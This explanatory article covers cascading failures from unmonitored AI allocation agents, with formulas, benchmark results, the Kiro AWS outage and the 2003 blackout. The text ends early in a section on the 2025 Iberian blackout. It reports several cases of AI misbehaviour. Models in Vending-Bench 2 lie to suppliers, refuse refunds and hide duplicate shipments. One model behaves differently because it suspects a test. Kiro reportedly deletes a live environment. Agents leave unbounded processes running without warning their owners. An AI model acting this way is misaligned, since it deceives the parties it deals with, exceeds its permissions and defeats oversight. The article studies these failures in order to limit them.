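# Cascading operational failures caused by unmonitored AI agents that allocate resources

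## What an allocation agent is and what makes a failure cascade

Software now makes many of the decisions that keep a supply chain or a data centre running, such as how many cases of a product to order, which truck takes which load and which server runs which program. An allocation agent is software that decides who or what gets a limited resource, without a person approving each decision. The resource may be shelf space, a truck, a repair crew, an hour at a loading dock or a computer's memory. The agent may be a two-line reorder rule or a large language model with access to a purchasing system.

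Most of these decisions are small, and most errors in them have small effects. A few errors grow into a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part of an operation causes the loss of others, which cause further losses. Allocation agents are well placed to start one because they usually have to take resources from one site to give them to another, and other agents then act on the result, often before a person has looked at it.

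### The loop

An allocation agent repeats four steps: it reads the state of the operation, decides, acts, and waits for the effect. Take a warehouse that stocks a detergent (the numbers are invented). It sells 50 cases a day, and its agent orders every Monday for delivery the following Monday. One Monday the stock record shows 400 cases on the shelves and 200 on a truck due on Wednesday. The agent's rule is to bring the total up to a target of 1,000:

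order = max(target − cases on the shelves − cases on the way, 0)

It therefore orders 400 cases. A week later, customers have bought 350 cases and both deliveries have arrived, leaving 650 on the shelves, so the agent orders 350 more.

The danger lies in the wait, when the agent has already committed money, trucks and floor space but has no result to show whether the decision was right. Sometimes the result is incomplete even when it arrives. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordering agent on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, that works through the same loop with a fixed number of days between orders and a fixed delivery time. Each day's sales equal the demand or the stock on hand, whichever is smaller. Once the stock runs out, the sales record no longer shows how much customers wanted, so Alibaba has to estimate the missing demand for its training data based on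 when the stock ran out.

### Rules, optimisers, trained controllers and language models

The detergent agent follows a rule, with a formula and a target written by a person. An optimiser uses a model of the operation, including its costs and limits, to search for the lowest-cost allocation, such as the assignment of forty loads to twelve trucks that needs the least driving. A trained controller has learned from past or simulated operations how to make decisions, and what it learned is stored in the weights of a neural network. A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions and can call tools or issue orders through it. Its instructions may be only a page of ordinary prose.

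In practice, one agent can combine these kinds. Alibaba's agent is a trained controller, but it keeps the formula above, and its network sets the target. The network produces five coefficients, which multiply five quantities: recent and longer-run past demand, near and distant forecasts, and a constant. Xie and colleagues report that this structure steers training away from obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is already full. They also say that the network can in principle learn to undo the structure, so it is not a safety limit.

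A language model may arrive at the rule by itself. In simulations of the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in supply-chain ordering, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, found that newer reasoning models often ordered up to a target, as the detergent agent does. But such a model may not do the same next week. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, separate deterministic agents, such as a heating controller, from probabilistic ones, whose actions nobody can predict. An engineer can work out what a reorder rule will do with a wrong stock count, but has to run a language-model agent many times to see how its responses vary.

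The evidence on cascades is uneven across these kinds. The large, well-documented cases, such as the North American blackout of 2003 and the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, involve conventional automation. Evidence about language-model agents comes mostly from simulations like the Beer Game work and from small incidents. Darius and colleagues derived their risks from the literature and from scenarios they constructed. Most public information about language-model agents already in use at companies comes from the companies themselves, which have more reason to announce savings than failures.

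### Headroom, triggers and cascades

Every site has a capacity, the most it can hold or process, and a load, what it currently holds or processes. Headroom is capacity minus load, which is how much more the site can absorb before it fails. Suppose the detergent aisle has room for 900 cases. Just before the second Monday's delivery it holds 250, so its headroom is 650, enough for the 400 cases on order.

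Now suppose a scanner fault had set the shelf count to zero on the first Monday. The agent would have counted 200 cases in total instead of 600 and ordered 800. The delivery would have brought the aisle to 1,050 cases, 150 more than it can hold. The scanner fault is the trigger, meaning the first fault or bad decision, as distinct from the process that spreads the damage.

Whether the failure becomes a cascade, in which each failure causes the next, depends on where the 150 cases go. If the staff put them in an empty trailer, the warehouse has had a single failure. If the cases block a loading dock, trucks queue outside and miss their later stops, and a shop across town runs out of unrelated goods.

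A failure cascade spreads along dependencies. *Influence of Clustering on Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) draws a dependency as an arrow from one system to another, meaning that the second can fail because the first did. Two systems that need each other have an arrow each way. The types of dependency in *Network resilience* (2020) include physical, cyber and logical ones. A truck's need for a free dock is physical, and an ordering agent's need for a correct stock count is cyber. A shared budget can create a logical dependency, because one site's overspending cuts what another may buy.

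Simultaneous failures form a cascade only if one causes another. If a faulty software update sets the shelf count to zero in ten warehouses on the same morning, ten aisles overflow, but no overflow causes another. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) classes this as a common-cause failure. It uses a separate class, escalating failure, for when one failure worsens an independent failure elsewhere or slows its repair. A common cause can also start a cascade. If each of the ten warehouses orders 400 cases too many, the supplier receives orders for 4,000 unneeded cases, and an eleventh warehouse with a perfect stock record may get nothing.

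The distinction matters for repair. Correcting the update stops the ten warehouses from repeating the error, but repairing the scanner does not clear the trucks already queuing at the dock.

The trigger of a cascade is easy to confuse with what lets it spread, even in the technical literature. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014) uses the 2003 blackout as its example of a cascade, since the loss of power interrupted communications, water supply and air traffic. It attributes the blackout to a software bug in the alarm system of a control room at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. But power lines failed after touching trees, not because the bug overloaded them. The bug disabled the alarms operators relied on to monitor the grid, so they did not know about the failures while there was still time to act.

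### What it means for an agent to be unmonitored

An agent is unmonitored when no person or automatic system both sees its actions and can stop them in time. This can happen in at least three ways, any of which could occur at the detergent warehouse.

The agent may send its orders straight to the supplier and keep no log, so nobody learns of the 800-case order until the truck arrives. Or it may log everything, but in a file that nobody opens or that goes to an analyst with no authority to cancel an order. This second case is probably the most deceptive, because an auditor who asks whether the company records its agent's actions will be told that it does. Third, managers may watch only a late result, such as the monthly storage bill. The agent orders weekly, so four or five orders can go out before the bill arrives. Engineers would call that gap the detection delay, the time from the first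 bad allocation until a person or system able to stop it detects it.

By definition, an allocation agent acts without a person approving each order, but it can still be well monitored. A simple check that holds any order above twice the usual 350 cases would have caught the order for 800, even with nobody in the building.

### Where allocation agents work in 2025 and 2026

C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, runs the whole logistics department of some of its customers, an arrangement called fourth-party logistics (4PL). According to Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world’s first AI tech* (2026), which carries the company's own announcement, its software autonomously handles 92% of these shipments, from creating the order to choosing the carrier and route to paying the carrier. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* attributes the figure to Jordan Kass, who heads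 the unit. The figure covers only 4PL customers, not all of the 37 million shipments the company manages in a year.

It is harder to establish how much human approval remains. The product page for C.H. Robinson's *Lean AI Planner* advertises planning, routing and the handling of exceptions "without manual intervention", and also a global team of experts behind the software. These claims are compatible, but a customer can't tell from them who could stop a run of bad bookings, or how quickly. Kass adds that the newest version will repair faults "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first". That is attractive when the repair is right, but a supervisor would need the missing alert to catch a wrong one.

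Other agents at the same company have narrower jobs. C.H. Robinson (2026) reports automated appointments across 42,000 locations, which allocate time at loading docks. Another set of agents handles missed pickups in less-than-truckload shipping, where one truck may carry freight from 20 shippers. One agent phones the carriers and another decides what to do next. The company credits them with a 42% cut in unnecessary return trips. In FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem*, C.H. Robinson vice president Greg West describes a "domino effect" in which a truck that has to come back the next day takes capacity from someone else's shipment. The agents are meant to limit this effect, but a wrong decision by one of them would spread in the same way. Automation is less complete for sea freight. In the company's press release *C.H. Robinson Debuts Lean AI for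 Ocean Shipping, Air Freight and Customs*, its technology chief acknowledges that booking needs more work, and customs brokers still handle validation and compliance.

In mid-2025, Amazon announced DeepFleet, a generative model to coordinate the movement of robots across its warehouses, and claimed that it improved their travel time by 10%. DeepFleet fits the definition because it allocates floor space and right of way, which are limited, and nobody could approve each robot's turn. The word "agentic" in a product announcement, however, is a poor guide to whether software allocates anything. Project Eluna, an agentic model that Amazon was installing at a Tennessee warehouse for the 2025 holiday season, does not fit the definition because it warns of bottlenecks and recommends what to do, but operators decide.

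The same goes for Walmart. In July 2025, the company described a system called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects surplus stock and automatically redirects it to the stores that need it (Walmart, 2025). Walmart attributes savings of more than $55 million to this system. The tools it labelled agentic only answered employees' questions and suggested next steps. In May 2025, Walmart had written that it was still weighing which actions agents could take alone and which still needed human approval, and that people and AI often worked best as a team (Walmart, 2025). The company has since become more confident, at least in its publicity. Its *Technology* page describes agents "deciding where inventory lives" and coordinating delivery, while "supporting the people who make it all happen".

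The clearest case in retail ordering is a trained controller at Alibaba. Xie and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, it managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sold on Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba, Amazon and the Chinese retailer JD.com had already used deep learning for inventory, but Xie and colleagues say full coverage sets their case apart. The coverage figure does not show whether planners can still hold an order. Alibaba judges the agent by two averages, the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the time that goods sit in the warehouse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the trade-off at about two days of warehouse time for one percentage point of stockouts. These averages are sensible for judging a policy, but one disastrous order among a million would hardly move them,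 so catching it requires monitoring individual orders.

Elsewhere in retail, people still make most purchasing decisions. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reported in June that retailers were only beginning to let AI decide what to order, and that some of the vendors were early in their work with American chains. Guitar Center, one retailer in the article, still used ordinary purchase orders and shipping notices with its suppliers.

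Cloud computing and electricity have relied on allocation agents for much longer, most of them rules and optimisers. In a large data centre, schedulers place programs on machines and other software adds or removes servers as traffic changes, far too often for a person to approve each step. Engineers set the limits and respond to alarms. Grid operators use optimisers to set the output of power plants every few minutes, while control room staff monitor the system. Darius and colleagues set one of their two scenarios in a smart grid where AI agents trade electricity among themselves. The first pattern they examined there was herding, in which the agents' similar behaviour makes the market unstable.

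## How an agent comes to make a bad allocation

The scanner fault in the detergent warehouse would have made the agent order 800 cases instead of 400, even though its rule was sound. A wrong number is the easiest cause to understand and probably the easiest to fix. An agent can also allocate badly because its target is a poor substitute for the real goal, nobody told it about a limit, it has permissions its task doesn't need, or it starts work that has no end.

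### Wrong or out-of-date data

Data can go out of date between when an agent reads it and when the agent acts. Suppose a utility's dispatch software reads the crew roster at midnight and assigns the day's repairs at seven. At six, two of the eight crews call in sick. The software still divides the repairs evenly among all eight and assigns a quarter of them to the two absent crews.

A language-model agent can also lose data it once had. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, with each run taking more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or drifted into what Petersson calls a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. If the detergent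 agent forgot the 200 cases on the truck, it would order 600 instead of 400. Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the point at which the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, filled up, so running out of room does not seem to explain them.

GPT-5.1, a later model, made a similar mistake when it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. The supplier had already gone out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes this case from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench.

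### Poor orders from correct data

An agent with correct data can still order badly. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five language models as inventory managers in five simulated settings. The simplest is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold papers are worthless. The best order is large enough to cover demand with a probability equal to the critical ratio:

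critical ratio = cost of one paper too few / (cost of one too few + cost of one too many)

Say a paper costs $3 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 (these numbers are for illustration). One paper too few costs $9 in lost profit and one too many costs $3, so the ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 75. People tend to order too close to average demand, here 50. Zhao and colleagues measure this bias with an anchoring factor, α:

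order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

An α of 0 gives the best order, and an α of 1 gives an order equal to average demand. GPT-4.1's α was 0.405, so in this example it would order about 65 papers and lose 2% of the best expected profit. GPT-4o's α was 0.925 to 1, so it would order about 50 and lose up to 11%. DeepSeek-V3's α was 1.375, so it would order about 41, fewer than average demand when it should order more, and lose about a fifth. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring.

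Zhao and colleagues also looked for demand chasing, in which a manager orders more after a busy day even though the days are unrelated, and found less of it in the models than in people. Wording the task in terms of losses instead of profits did not reverse the models' risk preferences. A prompt that asked for slower, more deliberate reasoning reduced anchoring, cutting the anchoring factor for Qwen-2.5-72B from 0.7 to 0.255.

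In a longer task, unsold goods carried over to the next period, and delivery times varied at random. The stock figures below are the number of periods of average demand the stock would cover.

| Model | Average cost per period | Stock held, in periods of demand | Share of periods out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 332 | 2.38 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 542 | 4.12 | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 649 | 6.76 | 26% |
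| DeepSeek-V3 | 794 | 1.69 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1,090 | 4.60 | 46% |

Qwen held almost three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and ran out just as often, so it must have been ordering at the wrong times. A manager who watched only the stockout rate would have missed the difference. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each order with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and by that measure Qwen's orders were clearly further off than GPT-4.1's. They conclude that the models perform worse when timing is uncertain than when quantities are. That is plausible, but the settings they tested also differ in other ways.

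All five models did badly in the Beer Game, where each agent's orders become the next agent's demand. Zhao and colleagues divided the variation in orders at one stage by the variation at the stage below it. A ratio above 1 means that the variation grew between the two stages, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had done best on the newsvendor problem, had the worst ratios, 19.22 and 28.61. When the agents could see their partners' information, Qwen's ratios fell from 13.78 and 23.07 to 4.45 and 10.73. GPT-4o's fell almost to zero, but only because it had begun to copy its partners.

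These models date from 2024 and 2025. The newer reasoning models that Long and colleagues tested in the same game often ordered up to a sensible target, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a system bought today. The uneven performance across tasks is more likely to last, since Zhao and colleagues found that a good score on one ordering problem was a weak predictor of the score on the next.

### Targets that stand in for the goal, and limits nobody wrote down

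A company cannot convey its whole purpose to an agent, so it sets a measurable target. A freight company that wants cheap and punctual delivery might tell its dispatch agent to keep trucks at least 90% full. The agent can meet that target by holding half-empty trucks until more freight arrives, but customers then get their goods two days late.

An agent with a suitable target can still make a bad allocation if it breaks a limit that nobody wrote down. Suppose warehouse staff never book two tankers at neighbouring docks, because the drivers need the lane between them to turn. Everyone on the day shift knows this, so nobody has put it in the scheduling system. The agent finds two neighbouring docks free and books a tanker at each, which leaves the drivers no room to turn.

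Experiments in which language models run small shops show both problems. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Anthropic's model Claude run a real shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), Claude could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase made no profit because its mistakes, and the discounts customers talked it into, added up. The second phase went better, but the team had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which changes helped.

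In December 2025 Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* set up a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with one agent to run it and a second to act as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second agent's supervision did not prevent this. Most shopkeepers would know not to make such purchases without a written rule against them. However, Anthropic's red teamers, whose job is to find a system's weaknesses, took part, which made the kiosk harder to run than an ordinary office shop.

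Readers can easily overlook how much people do in these real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines whose agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. For a fee, Andon Labs' staff could help with ordering and with physical work such as restocking. Any of them might notice a strange order, so the machines are a poor test of what an agent does when nobody is watching.

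### What has improved in simulated shops

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may cheat it, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

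Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged about $8,000, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. The best Grok model went from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the newest scores, reported in November by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with $16,484. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

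The best models have improved mainly in persistence. Andon Labs finds that they keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that ruined runs in 2025, and that they buy at good prices. The new version also gave the models better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. According to Andon Labs, as relayed by 新智元, Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and recalled the benchmark's paper. It assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. It also bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. A model that suspects a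 test may well behave differently in a real shop, so its score, whether high or low, is uncertain evidence of how it would manage one.

A narrow target can lead an agent to deceive the businesses it deals with. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 state that only the final bank balance counts. In its September tests, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous prices were about 21% lower than they really were. It also refused refunds to customers. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. In a real supply chain, a supplier that shipped an order twice but recorded it once would overestimate its remaining stock, and its own ordering agent would then work from wrong data. High scores don't require such conduct, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra outscored all three models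 and never lied.

### Work that has no end

An agent can also waste resources on a task that was reasonable when it began. Suppose a manager asks an agent to watch the temperature of a cold store until a repair is finished. The agent starts a program that checks every minute, but it receives no signal when the repair is over. After a hundred repairs, a hundred such programs are running, competing for server capacity with the software that schedules the trucks.

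Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to cause this sort of waste. They gave language-model agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, let them run any program, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. The agents were general assistants, but they allocated one limited resource, their owners' computing capacity.

The researchers tried four times to trap agents in a loop, and two of the attempts failed. An agent called Ash, asked to keep checking its files until nothing changed, stopped after about three minutes. In another attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but corrected the mistake after six minutes.

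The other two attempts left something running. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that file in case it went stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

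In the last attempt, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, always with a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which is very little, at most a thousandth of what a model writes during one year of Vending-Bench 2. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely, which is more worrying because such a job keeps using the machine after everyone has forgotten the conversation.

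In a separate test, a researcher filled an email server by sending more than ten messages with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the owner confirmed that the server no longer worked. The sender supplied the data, so the agent did not create the load by itself, but it was at fault for never telling its owner that space was running out.

People can also misjudge these loops. The idea for the tests came from an earlier incident in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages.

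### Permissions wider than the task, and the Kiro dispute

An agent that books repair crews needs to read the roster and write to the calendar. If it can also delete the roster, one bad decision can leave every crew without work orders. Companies often grant this extra access because giving an agent an employee's login is easier than working out which permissions it needs.

The best-known case occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. In *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Jacobs cites four people familiar with the matter and reports that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system without human intervention. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the system's environment (the set-up in which it ran). AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, was down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Kiro is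 not an allocation agent in the everyday sense, but deleting an environment takes computing resources away from a running service.

Amazon disputes the explanation. In a statement, it blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It adds that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer asked about it, and that compute, storage and databases kept working. It calls the interruption brief but does not give its length. Employees told reporters that another AI tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

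Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have given the same command, but most engineers would at least have asked a colleague first. An engineer repairing Cost Explorer would normally know that customers were using it and that deleting the environment would cut them off until it was rebuilt, which is a drastic remedy for a fault in one part of the system. Amazon says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so a person might also have been surprised that the system allowed the deletion, and stopped to check. Software that checks only whether a command is allowed would not stop for that reason.

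People delete the wrong things too, which is presumably why AWS normally requires a second person's approval. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times reported employees' account that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the operator using them. The engineers involved did not need the usual second approval. Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that default protects little if engineers can let the agent proceed without asking, as they reportedly did here.

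The access rights explain why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro chose it. Amazon's statement includes neither Kiro's task nor a log of its decisions. A careful engineer would probably have stopped at the delete command, but nobody outside Amazon can be sure without that information. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. This makes sense whichever account is right, because a reviewer can catch a reckless agent or a careless engineer.

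### Why most bad allocations stay local

The Kiro outage in December lasted almost as long as the AWS outage of October 2025, which Jacobs puts at 15 hours. The October outage took down major applications, including ChatGPT, while the Kiro outage, by Amazon's account, only stopped customers from looking at their costs. A failure spreads only if something else depends on the part that failed, and a company's website depends on its servers but can run for a day without a cost report.

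Many bad allocations never spread beyond the first site, because it has enough spare capacity to absorb them. If the detergent warehouse had ordered 100 cases too many, they would have fitted on the shelf, and the agent would have ordered 100 fewer the next Monday. The *Wall Street Journal* kiosk used up its resources, but no other shop relied on its money or stock.

An ordering agent is less isolated than a shop kiosk or a cost report because each of its orders draws on a supplier's stock. A supplier with plenty of stock will fill a mistaken order and may never notice the mistake, but if the supplier is nearly out, the order takes goods that another customer needs.

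The length of a delay also matters. A shop with three days of stock will not run out if a blocked dock delays its delivery by two days. If the dock stays blocked for five days, the shop has empty shelves for two days, and its own agent starts placing orders in response.

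## How overload moves from one site to the next

When a parcel hub closes, its parcels still need sorting, so an agent has to send them to other hubs. The closure therefore affects other businesses more directly than a shop's empty shelves do, which affect them through the orders the shop's agent places.

### Where the load of a closed site goes

*Load redistribution* is the movement of load from a failed site to the sites still working. *Cascading failures in spatially-embedded random networks* (2013) describes how it becomes a cascade. Any site whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, which moves more load, and the process repeats until the remaining sites can carry everything or no sites remain.

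In another example with invented numbers, five parcel hubs can each sort 100 parcels a minute. Each handles 80, so its utilisation (load divided by capacity) is 80%. A burst pipe closes one hub, and the agent divides its 80 parcels a minute equally among the other four, which brings each of them to exactly 100. If each hub had been handling 85 parcels a minute, only five more, the other four would have had to handle 106.25 each, and all of them would have failed too.

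The same calculation works for any number of equal hubs, n, with capacity C and utilisation u. The total load is n × u × C, so after one loss:

load on each survivor = n × u × C / (n − 1)

This is no more than C only if:

u ≤ (n − 1) / n

When one of several equal hubs closes and its work is split evenly among the rest, they overload if the hubs were already running above a certain share of their capacity. That threshold is 50% for two hubs, 80% for five and 95% for twenty. A larger network can therefore run closer to capacity, but if it exceeds its threshold, one closure brings down twenty hubs instead of five.

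Equal sharing is the most favourable case. An agent told to minimise driving would probably send all the parcels to the nearest hub. If each hub were handling 60, the nearest would have 120 and fail. The next would have 180, and so on until all five had failed, even though 60% utilisation is well below the threshold. If one neighbour has to take everything, utilisation can't safely exceed 50%.

After surviving one closure, a network is less able to survive another. In the first example, the four remaining hubs are completely full, but the threshold for four hubs is 75%. To be safe against a second closure, the company would have to turn away 100 of its 400 parcels a minute. These calculations leave out growth in the total load, which often happens in computing because programs retry failed requests.

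### How a reward for full sites uses up the headroom

Suppose each of five hubs can handle 100 parcels a minute and currently handles 64. More than a third of the capacity is idle, so the manager rewards the agent for raising utilisation. The agent closes one hub and divides the 320 parcels among the other four, which raises utilisation from 64% to 80%. This also lowers the highest utilisation at which the network can survive losing a hub from 80% to 75%. If a burst pipe had closed a hub before the change, the remaining four would have handled 80 parcels each. Now the remaining three would receive nearly 107 each, and all three would fail.

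The agent receives this reward every day, but the missing headroom harms the company only when a hub closes unexpectedly. If that happens once in three years on average, most one-year records contain no such closure, and an agent trained on one of them would not learn to leave room for it. This can happen even with accurate data and working rules if the reward leaves out headroom. A human planner under the same incentive could make the same mistake, but an agent can adjust the network every week, moving it a little closer to the threshold each time.

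### Counting failures with the branching model

A simpler model ignores loads and only counts failures. Suppose each failure causes m others on average. The first failure causes m more, those cause m² more between them, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9, and 20 when m is 0.95, so a small loss of headroom does far more damage in a network where m is already close to 1. Once m reaches 1, the sum grows without bound, and in a real network only the number of sites limits the expected damage.

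These are averages, and single incidents can differ widely from them. If the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, 41% of first failures at m = 0.9 cause no others. A company could have several incidents in a row that don't spread and conclude that its network was sound, even though the average of ten failures comes mostly from a few very large cascades.

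The model's main weakness is that m stays the same throughout a cascade. When the hubs handle 80 each, the first closure causes no further failures, but a second would bring down the remaining three. The model also treats all sites as alike, so it can't help a manager decide which one most needs protection.

### Networks with a few very busy sites

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, take the shape of the network into account. In their model, every pair of sites exchanges one unit of goods, data or energy at each step, along the shortest route between them. A site's load is the number of these routes that pass through it. Its capacity is:

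capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

The tolerance, α, is the spare capacity as a share of the initial load. Each site starts at 83% utilisation when α is 0.2 and at 50% when α is 1. Motter and Lai removed one site, recalculated the shortest routes, removed every site now over capacity, and repeated the last two steps until no more sites failed.

The test networks had about 5,000 sites, a few of which had very many links. Removing a random site usually did little harm. Removing one of the busiest, at an α of 0.2, shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even at an α of 1, the largest group of sites still connected to one another shrank by more than 20%. Networks in which every site had exactly three links had no cascades even at an α of 0.05.

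The loss of a large hub likely overloads its smaller neighbours because sites that keep spare capacity in proportion to their load have little of it when they are small. A hub handling 1,000 parcels a minute may have neighbours that handle 200 each. If each neighbour keeps 20% spare, it can take only 40 more parcels a minute, so replacing the hub would take 25 neighbours.

Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the power grid of the western United States. Removing one heavily loaded site left less than half the grid connected, even with α at 1. The model wrongly assumes that electricity follows the shortest route, and it leaves out grid operators' ability to cut demand, so that figure is not a forecast. The broader finding that the damage depends heavily on which site fails first seems more reliable. A parcel company could test it by removing each hub in turn from a copy of its own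 network.

*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same model to connections instead of sites and gives an example in which the overloads appear far from the broken connection. A supervisor would therefore have to check the whole network each time a hub closes, because someone who watched only the hub's neighbours could miss the next failure.

### The blackout of August 2003

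On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. The automation involved was conventional alarm software and protective relays.

At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and at 14:41 its server failed. The system automatically moved the programs, including the still-stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server. By 15:08 its diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed it. They didn't check with the operators, who were still receiving no alarms and didn't know it.

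During the next hour, FirstEnergy lost four of its large 345-kilovolt lines.

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Touched a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Touched a tree |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Touched a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis-Star | Above 120% | A relay reacted to the overload |

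The first three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. None was over its emergency rating, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna-Juniper failed, the load on Star-South Canton rose from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. The smaller 138-kilovolt lines then became overloaded, which made them heat up and sag, several of them into trees or other wires. One of these, Dale-West Canton, stayed in service at 160% to 180% of its normal rating until 16:05:55, two seconds before Sammis-Star disconnected.

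From then on, the protective relays spread the failure. A relay disconnects a line when it measures the high current and low voltage of a short circuit, but a badly overloaded line can produce the same readings. The relay on Sammis-Star therefore disconnected a line that had no short circuit, and its load moved to other lines, where more relays did the same. Although each relay protected its own line from damage, together they helped shut down more than 508 generating units by 16:13.

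Operators could have stopped this earlier through load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost.

Moving the load elsewhere would not have been enough. AEP, a neighbouring utility, noticed the strain on the Star-South Canton line and asked for a 350-megawatt cut in power trades across the region. The Task Force calculated that this would have made little difference, because the line was mostly supplying local customers.

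FirstEnergy's operators shed no load because they didn't know they needed to. AEP phoned at 14:32 to report that Star-South Canton had briefly disconnected, and called again at 15:19. The operators replied that they had no alarm and saw no problem. They began to understand the situation only at about 15:45. Working alarms would have given them more time, though perhaps not enough. They had no simulator training for emergencies and no automatic load shedding. It would also have been hard to decide to black out part of Cleveland to prevent a failure that had not yet happened.

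The cascade stopped partly because the disturbance weakened with distance and partly because denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb it. Most of New England separated from the rest of the grid and kept its power because its generation and demand came back into balance. Engineers divide an operation into cells so that parts of it can separate and keep running in the same way.

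### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Failures can spread across a grid through rising voltage as well as through shifted load. Rising voltage caused the blackout in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the investigation in the briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

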